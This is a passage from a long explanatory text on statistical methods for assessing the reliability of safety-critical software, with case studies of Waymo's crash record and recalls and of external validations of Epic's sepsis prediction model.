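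The qualification tests measured the antenna itself instead of relying on the score that had guided its evolution, so they could have exposed a design that merely exploited that score. An antenna's signal strength also varies smoothly with direction and frequency, so engineers can use measurements at a few hundred points to infer a good deal about the points between them. Tests of software do not offer this assurance, because a single branch can change a program's output for one input without changing any others.

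## Testing for rare failures

Software can handle thousands of similar inputs correctly and fail on the next, so the most direct evidence about rare failures comes from running the system on a great many demands drawn from its operational profile. If it never fails, the number of demands determines how low a failure probability the assessor can claim.

### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability of failure on demand and R = 1 − p the probability of handling a demand correctly. If demands are independent, the system gets through n of them without a failure with probability Rⁿ. Suppose an assessor wants to claim that the failure probability is below some p. A system that fails with exactly that probability would pass the test by luck with probability Rⁿ, and a worse system would pass less often. The confidence level of the claim is the probability that this luck does not occur:

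C = 1 − Rⁿ

When p is small, ln(R) is close to −p, so solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test needs about 3/p demands without a failure, and for 99% confidence it needs about 4.6/p. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these figures for the reliability levels in a standard for industrial safety systems, and the table below extends them. Its last column gives the running time for a single system if each hour of operation counts as one demand.

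| Failure probability p | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Running time for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years |
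| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 years |

The rule of three also applies to small medical studies. DAIRET flagged all 25 patients with referable disease in Lodi, which supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than about 12% of such patients. If a test produces one failure, the number of cases needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

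### When the rule applies

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because developers often put the hours from a log of past operation into the formula and claim a reliability level. In a typical case, a client has records of about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system, which by the formula is more than enough to claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁷ per hour. But the calculation is valid only if future inputs have the same distribution as those in the log, somebody noticed every failure, and each run is independent of earlier ones.

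Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical, not just similar. Their example is a program that stops performing its critical function when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The supplier's log leaves out maintenance, so the combination never appears there. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the program will occasionally fail, however long the log was. In general, if one demand in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the log, the log alone can't support a claimed failure probability below one in 1,000.

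Hidden dependencies cause similar problems. One developer assured assessors that its program did not use GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

The rule is practical when the target is modest and engineers can reproduce real demands. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Littlewood (2000) recounts in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the evidence for the safety case included intensive testing, but that the tests were not representative of real demands. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only 10⁻³, and a re-examination of the plant's wider safety case showed that this was enough. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, roughly the number required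 for 99% confidence in 10⁻⁴.

### Flight control and self-driving cars

Some aircraft functions have far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. A failure-free test would have to run about three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the target.

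Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a Bayesian argument. Suppose an assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50%. To conclude that the chance of failure in a 10-hour mission is no more than 10⁻⁹, the assessor would need to see about 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, which is the same order of magnitude that Butler and Finelli found.

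Road deaths are more frequent than that, but still too rare to test for before release. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure rule to the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

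A fleet that drives this far will probably have some fatal crashes, even if it is as safe as human drivers. Estimating its death rate takes more driving, because the precision depends on the number of deaths. With x deaths, the 95% interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate in each direction. A precision of 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths and for more common events.

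| What the test has to show at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no such event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

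Given these figures, crash and injury rates are realistic measures for a large fleet. Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. But a low crash rate supports a claim about deaths only with an assumption about how often the system's crashes are fatal. That share may differ from the share for human drivers, because a self-driving car may crash in different ways.

### Repairing faults during testing

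Developers usually repair a fault once a test exposes it, then test again. Reliability growth models extrapolate the improvement across versions to estimate the reliability of the latest one. Because this approach uses evidence from every version, it might seem to need much less testing.

Butler and Finelli tried such a model on data from six programs whose faults researchers had removed one by one. For one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, a drop by a factor of about four per repair on the fitted line. A flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the 10⁻⁹ target. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would achieve this, but the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five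 programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

Littlewood reports similar diminishing returns from debugging a command and control system. The system's estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130, but the total testing time rose from 22 times that estimate to 70 times. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

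### Faster tests and more dangerous ones

Simulation can present inputs faster than they arise in use. If one test takes s seconds, a mission contains N inputs and the permitted failure probability per mission is P, the expected testing time until a failure is sN/P. Butler and Finelli's flight-control system handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so at a tenth of a second per test the expected time is 1.1 million years. With the same s and P, it would be 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour and 1.3 years for one that receives one a day. Butler and Finelli concluded that accelerated testing works only for systems that receive inputs infrequently, which usually also take longer to process each input.

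Cheap computing weakens this conclusion. If 10,000 simulators each ran at 1,000 times real speed, they would cover 10¹⁰ hours in about six weeks. The harder problem is that the resulting bound applies only to the simulated operational profile. If one real hour in a million contains a situation that the simulator can't represent, such as an unusual reflection that confuses a camera, no amount of simulation can by itself support a claim of a failure rate below one in a million hours. Each simulated run also needs an oracle to determine whether the system behaved correctly.

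Testers can save time by concentrating on situations where failures are likely. Importance sampling draws test cases from a distribution Q that contains many dangerous situations, and corrects for this by weighting each result:

p = Σ Q(x) · (P(x) / Q(x)) · F(x)

As before, P is the operational profile and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. If Q gives nonzero probability to every input on which the system can fail, Q(x) cancels and the sum is the ordinary failure probability.

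Suppose one demand in a million is dangerous. If a system passes 3,000 tests drawn only from dangerous demands, the zero-failure rule gives a bound of 10⁻³ on its probability of failure on those demands. Multiplying by the 10⁻⁶ probability of a dangerous demand gives an overall bound of 10⁻⁹, after 3,000 tests instead of 3 billion. But this assumes that the system essentially never fails on ordinary demands. If it fails on one ordinary demand in a million, the true failure probability is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the claimed bound. A learning system can easily fail on inputs that look harmless to people, so testers may not know which demands are dangerous.

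Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that developers have used importance sampling to test complete self-driving systems. They add that such methods typically need validated simulation models, detailed data or a full set of prior assumptions. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed, but someone still has to show that the chosen situations and their estimated frequencies are right.

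### Redundant versions

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware faults by installing several copies of a component. Copies of the same program would all fail together, so the equivalent for software is to have separate teams write different versions and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on an input with probability p, and they fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability

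3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p²

If three versions of a program fail independently, each with probability 10⁻⁶ per run, the probability that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹². A system that takes the majority output and runs once a second would then fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, although each version needs only enough testing to establish 10⁻⁶. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the probability of failure per hour could be anything from 0 to about 1%.

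In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the finding.

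Littlewood explains that separate programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and that versions can fail together even without shared mistakes because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a hard group of inputs makes up 0.1% of use, and each version fails on 20% of that group and never on other inputs. Each version then has a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the versions fail independently within the hard group, at least two of three fail on 10.4% of it, so a majority vote is wrong with probability 1.04 × 10⁻⁴. Voting therefore only roughly halves the failure probability, whereas full independence would reduce it to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

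Automatic programming can produce many versions of a program with little effort. In 1998 Robert Feldt evolved 80 controllers for a system that stops aircraft on a runway, varying the genetic programming settings to make them differ. The programs failed on different cases to some extent, but the best ones showed limited diversity. Whatever the settings, if every search uses tests that omit the same requirement, all the resulting programs may violate it.

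Testing can't justify the assumption that versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Even if the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, hundreds of times higher, 100 years of testing would most likely produce no joint failure.

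Littlewood describes a more promising design, in which a complex primary system has a very simple backup. The assessor doesn't estimate how often the backup fails, but how likely it is to contain any fault at all. On the cautious assumption that a faulty backup fails whenever the primary system does,

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(backup has a fault)

Multiplying 10⁻⁴ for the primary system by 10⁻² for the backup gives 10⁻⁶. This still assumes that the two events are independent, but that is more plausible than assuming that the same inputs are never difficult for two complex programs. The design could suit a neural network backed up by a simple emergency-stop program, if the stop program uses separate sensors. The 10⁻² has the weakest support, because it is based on proofs, reviews and experience with similar programs rather than a count of failures.

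### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure rule does not use evidence from before the test, such as a proof about the emergency-stop program. Bayesian inference can include this evidence, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. When a test has no failures, the details of that distribution can strongly affect the result, and assessors may have chosen those details for mathematical convenience.

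Conservative Bayesian inference can start from a single prior belief instead of a full prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose developers aim for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and before road testing the assessor is 90% sure that they have achieved it. The assessor wants to end up 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, meaning its death rate is at most b = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Many prior distributions are consistent with the assessor's initial belief, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

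For a test without failures, the least favourable prior has only two points. It places the 90% at ε, because among cars that meet the goal, those that barely meet it are the least likely to pass. It places the other 10% just above b, because among cars worse than human drivers, those that are only slightly worse are the most likely to pass. If θ is the initial belief, Bayes' theorem gives the following odds after n miles without a death:

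(θ / (1 − θ)) · exp(n(b − ε))

The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so n(b − ε) must equal ln(19/9), or 0.747, which makes n 69 million miles. The table gives the results for other initial beliefs. The figures for 10% and 90% match those that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Initial belief that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
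| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The 50% row nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. In the last row, an assessor who starts out 95% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs no road testing to claim that it is as safe as they are. The claim then depends entirely on the reasons for that initial belief. To support such a belief, Zhao and colleagues suggest verified safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, together with records of how often similar systems turned out to be free of safety faults. Few such records can exist for a new technology, and road tests of feasible length can't confirm a belief about a rate of one death in nine billion miles.

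When failures occur, the method requires far more miles than other methods do. If 43 people had died, it would require 79 billion miles under the 90% belief to support a death rate 20% below the human one. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely at the start would require 6.4 billion.

An assessment is conservative only for a particular claim and statistical model. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the least favourable prior for a different claim, that a system will handle its next m demands without failure. This prior differs from the two-point prior above. Zhao and colleagues show that using the least favourable prior for one claim to assess another gives overly optimistic results.

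Independence between demands matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that when an assessor doubted it, the guaranteed confidence in the system first rose as failure-free evidence accumulated, then fell towards zero. A long run without failure can also result from a spell of easy conditions. If the assessor can't rule this out, a very long run eventually becomes better evidence of an easy spell than of a good system.

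### Robustness checks weighted by use

An ordinary test case provides one result for one input. Dong and colleagues get more from each case by also examining the inputs around it. Verifiers usually ask whether any small change to an image can alter a network's answer. Dong and colleagues instead estimate the share of small changes that lead to a wrong answer, and weight that share by how often inputs of this kind occur in use. If the input space consists of small cells, the probability of misclassifying a random input is

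Σ P(cell) · (share of the cell that the system misclassifies)

Suppose 99.9% of use falls in cells where the system misclassifies one input in a million, and 0.1% falls in cells where it misclassifies one in 100. The overall probability of misclassification is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the rarely used cells account for 10⁻⁵ of it.

The method mainly reduces the number of expert labels needed. If all inputs in a cell should have the same answer, one label covers every computer-generated variation in it, so a developer can test thousands of versions of a photograph without asking the expert again. The cells must be small enough for this assumption to hold, but a photograph has so many pixels that there are far too many small cells to check individually. The assessor has to sample them and estimate how often inputs fall in each one, so the zero-failure rule limits what the sample can show about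 cells nobody examined.

### Logs that don't record the type of failure

Even a long, representative log may omit important details. The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad considers a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows the driving software's plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous plan (a miss). Many logs record that a failure occurred but not whether it was a false alarm or a miss.

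The types can be hard to establish afterwards. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on how they model the other road users.

In Salako and Muhammad's example, the assessor is initially 90% sure that the monitor's total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision and wants 95% confidence in a weaker bound. As long as no failure occurs, ignoring the distinction between false alarms and misses doesn't change the number of decisions required. If the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to restore the 95% confidence, while one who uses the type, and can justify a tiny minimum probability for both false alarms and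 misses, needs about 10¹³, a thousand times as many.

If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the total failure probability, no number of correct decisions is enough. Under the initial belief, it could then be that the only errors any good monitor makes are false alarms, so a single miss would rule out every good monitor and leave only the bad ones. This interpretation of the evidence is extreme, but nothing the assessor knows excludes it.

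An assessor who ignores the type of failure can therefore reach an optimistic conclusion even with a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible division of the recorded failures into false alarms and misses, and reporting the lowest confidence. Two failures can be divided in only three ways. Recording the type from the start is better still, because false alarms and misses usually have very different consequences. The thousandfold difference comes from an illustrative case with extreme targets, and Salako and Muhammad did not convert failures per decision into crashes or injuries.

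### What an update does to earlier evidence

A failure-free log is evidence about the version of the software that produced it. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat a repaired program as new and count only its operation since the repair. The repair may have introduced a fault worse than the one it removed, and an improving trend across earlier versions can't rule this out.

This rule is hard to follow for software that changes often. The fleet of 100 cars in Kalra and Paddock's example would drive about 1.8 million miles in a month, so with monthly updates, no version could accumulate more than a small fraction of the 275 million miles needed for a claim about deaths. Retraining a neural network can also change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update, so developers can't easily limit new tests to the part they changed.

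Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence an assessor can carry over from one version of a system to the next. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death. With an initial belief of 90%, that record supports 95% confidence that A is as safe as human drivers. The assessor must now judge version B, and has some confidence that it is at least as safe as A.

| Belief that B is at least as safe as A | Further miles without a death for B |
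|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With a doubt of just 1%, B needs more than a quarter of the original test. At 80%, B needs more driving than A did. The assessor had a direct reason to be 90% sure that A met its goal, but knows about B only through the comparison with A. If the assessor has equally good direct evidence for B, it may be better to assess B on its own.

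Driving A for longer at first reduces the number of miles that B has to drive, but eventually increases it. In the worst case that the method considers, A is extremely safe and B is slightly worse than human drivers. A long failure-free record for A makes this case more likely relative to the case where both versions are poor.

Developers sometimes cite a falling rate of "disengagements", when a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, as evidence that each version is safer than the last. Zhao and colleagues accept such trends for planning tests but not for safety claims. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. As the system improves, they may also pay less attention, which reduces disengagements without making the car safer. The trend can't reveal a fault in the newest version until that fault causes a failure.

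The same problem arises when the software's surroundings change but the software doesn't. Zhao and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a car that moves from one city to another, replacing the belief that the new version is no worse with the belief that the second city is no more dangerous. To reuse evidence after either change, developers need specific reasons for the relevant belief, such as a comparison of road conditions or a rerun of every test that the earlier version passed.

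## Field studies and randomised trials

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to support a claim about fatal crashes. A record of this size shows how a system performs in real traffic. To judge whether the record is good, researchers need to know what would have happened without the system, which they can estimate from a benchmark or measure in a randomised trial.

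### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash counts for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Up to June 2026, it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or 55 fewer in total. The unrounded reduction of 94.82% implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 observed. The city figures fit this, with one such crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

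Three is a small number, so chance matters. Crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, under which a fleet that has λ crashes on average has exactly k with probability e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!. As with the exact interval for accuracy, the limits are the averages at which the observed count would just become surprising:

P(3 or more | λ_L) = 0.025 and P(3 or fewer | λ_U) = 0.025

The solutions are λ_L = 0.62 and λ_U = 8.77. Dividing by 58 gives 1.1% and 15.1% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The benchmark would have to be more than six times the true human rate to explain the whole difference.

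The count is slightly uncertain because Waymo uses the police report to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Two more serious crashes would change the estimate to 91%, with an interval of 80% to 97%.

### How the human benchmark works

The human figures come from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make a fleet that is as safe as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

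Waymo's cars spend more time in some districts than others, so the benchmark weights each district's human crash rate r by the share w of Waymo's miles driven there:

benchmark = Σ w · r

Suppose human drivers have 0.5 serious crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 0.1 in its suburbs. A fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre gets a benchmark of 0.42. An unweighted average of the two rates would give 0.30.

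The real benchmark varies almost as much, from 0.10 in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. The Bay Area has 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the expected serious crashes, so an error in its benchmark would affect the overall estimate most. Even so, halving that benchmark would only reduce the estimate from 95% to 93%.

Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to police, while Waymo must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo therefore assumes, following an NHTSA estimate, that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. It corrects for this only in its figure for crashes with any injury, which shows 82% fewer crashes than the human benchmark (about 183 against 1,024). Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 696 and the reduction 74%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag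 deployments are uncorrected, so they are probably slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

The benchmark can't account for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It may also come from a different year than the driving it is compared with. In a data file in its release notes, Waymo (2025) pairs driving up to June 2025 with a human benchmark from 2022.

### Independent checks

Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made their own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They read the crash descriptions that companies file with NHTSA and judged which crashes a driver would have had to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million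 miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The reduction of 68% is smaller than Waymo's own figures because it covers crashes that are less serious. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that the IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. A Waymo spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study confirmed the company's earlier analyses. According to Collision Repair Mag, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for humans. The Austin figure means little, because at the overall human rate only about two crashes would be expected in the 555,000 miles studied there.

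The IIHS team did its own counting but depended on Waymo's mileage and on operators' descriptions of crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify such descriptions from all operators and compared the results with other fields in the same reports. In 237 of 512 crashes where the report named a police agency, the description didn't mention the police and the model judged the crash not reportable. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion for only seven. Counts based on descriptions alone can therefore make these cars look better than they are.

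Jang also examined why crashes of driverless cars injure people less often. A human-driven car always has someone inside, but 52% of the driverless-car crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human-driven cars. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the injury rate rose from 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Occupied trips may also differ in route and speed, and this calculation can't separate those effects from the effect of having someone inside.

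Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes are also down by 82%. A rough calculation supports the reply. If Waymo's injury crashes had been 1.56 times as frequent (the ratio between Jang's 44% and 28%), they would still be down by about 72%. If the correction for unreported human injuries were also removed, the reduction would be 59%.

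Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved too much caution. In October 2025, one of its cars stopped in a lane of a freeway it wasn't equipped to use. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

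Nothing in that account suggests that any vehicle touched the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison counts only crashes with contact. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same rule applies to both sides of the comparison. However, neither figure includes the harm that a badly placed car causes to others without being touched.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers as well as careful ones. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be useful, but says nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims across 25 million miles than drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment.

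### Deaths, investigations and recalls

Waymo publishes no separate death rate because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the US rate in Kalra and Paddock's example, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, so even no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate was lower. The count of serious crashes includes any fatal ones.

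Such small numbers are harder to interpret because Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of who is at fault. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas, outside the five areas in the comparison, after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A few crashes like this could dominate a fatality rate. Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence depends on the simulation being realistic.

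Regulators have mostly investigated behaviour that crash rates don't reveal. Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that nobody was injured. NHTSA thought there had probably been earlier, unreported incidents, given how far the fleet had driven.

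Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after reports that its cars had failed to stop for school buses. Its safety chief said that updates completed in November had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for them, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The statement didn't include how many stopped buses the cars had encountered or how often human drivers pass them. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the known violations had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

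Other recalls in 2026 also concerned unusual situations:

| Month | Fault | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Cars could slow down for a flooded road without stopping | Restricted driving in bad weather |
| June | Cars drove into closed freeway construction zones, at least 13 times | Kept cars off freeways while it worked on a fix |
| November | Cars could enter and continue in a closed freeway lane | Stopped freeway driving after California banned it |
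| November | Cars could respond poorly to manual traffic control at intersections | Completed an update before the recall |

The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The flooding recall, which followed an incident with an empty car, covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

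NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car's collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the child ran out from behind a parked SUV, and the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

### One operator, many versions, mild weather

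The crash record covers only Waymo's cars and doesn't apply to other companies' cars. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other operator had published enough mileage data. The record also excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

Waymo pools every software version since its driverless service began. It argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that most of the miles are recent. Its newer figures allow a partial check on recent software. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 94% reduction, on just over 220 million miles up to March. This implies three observed crashes, the same number as in the earlier data, so the fleet had no recorded serious crashes in the three months to March, when human drivers would have had about eight. Those months alone support a reduction of at least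 54%, the lower limit of a 95% interval. This is good evidence about recent software as a group, but a version in use for two weeks would have little evidence of its own.

### External validation of the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can test a prediction model more directly than anyone can test a car, because they have records of what happened to each patient. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or period not used to develop it. In a well-known example, Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, so its failure shows that using a classical method does not protect against poor data.

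Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64) across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 12% involved sepsis.

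The model did even worse in the comparison with doctors. Wong and colleagues found that it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Much of the difference from Epic's figures comes from the definition of a correct prediction. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores generated after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical value. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

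The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by reflecting that suspicion. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model did no better than chance in a later evaluation that used only data from before any relevant tests or treatment.

### The revised model at four health systems

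The second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model, released in 2022, uses boosted trees and can be tuned on each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. For each health system, they chose the alert threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases analysed.

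| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results broadly agreed with the developer's. The new version also beat the old one at every site. However, a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At Michigan, a threshold of 35 would catch fewer than 60% of cases, because reaching 60% there required a threshold of 14.

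The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. Counting those patients as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

The model was already in use during the study, so its own alerts could have made it look more accurate. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to place those orders, the patient could be counted as having sepsis and the alert as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

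### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it is used on. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the first model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, as when GPT-4o faced a larger share of harder reading questions. If the error rate on each type of case x stays the same, the overall error rate can change by at most

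½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

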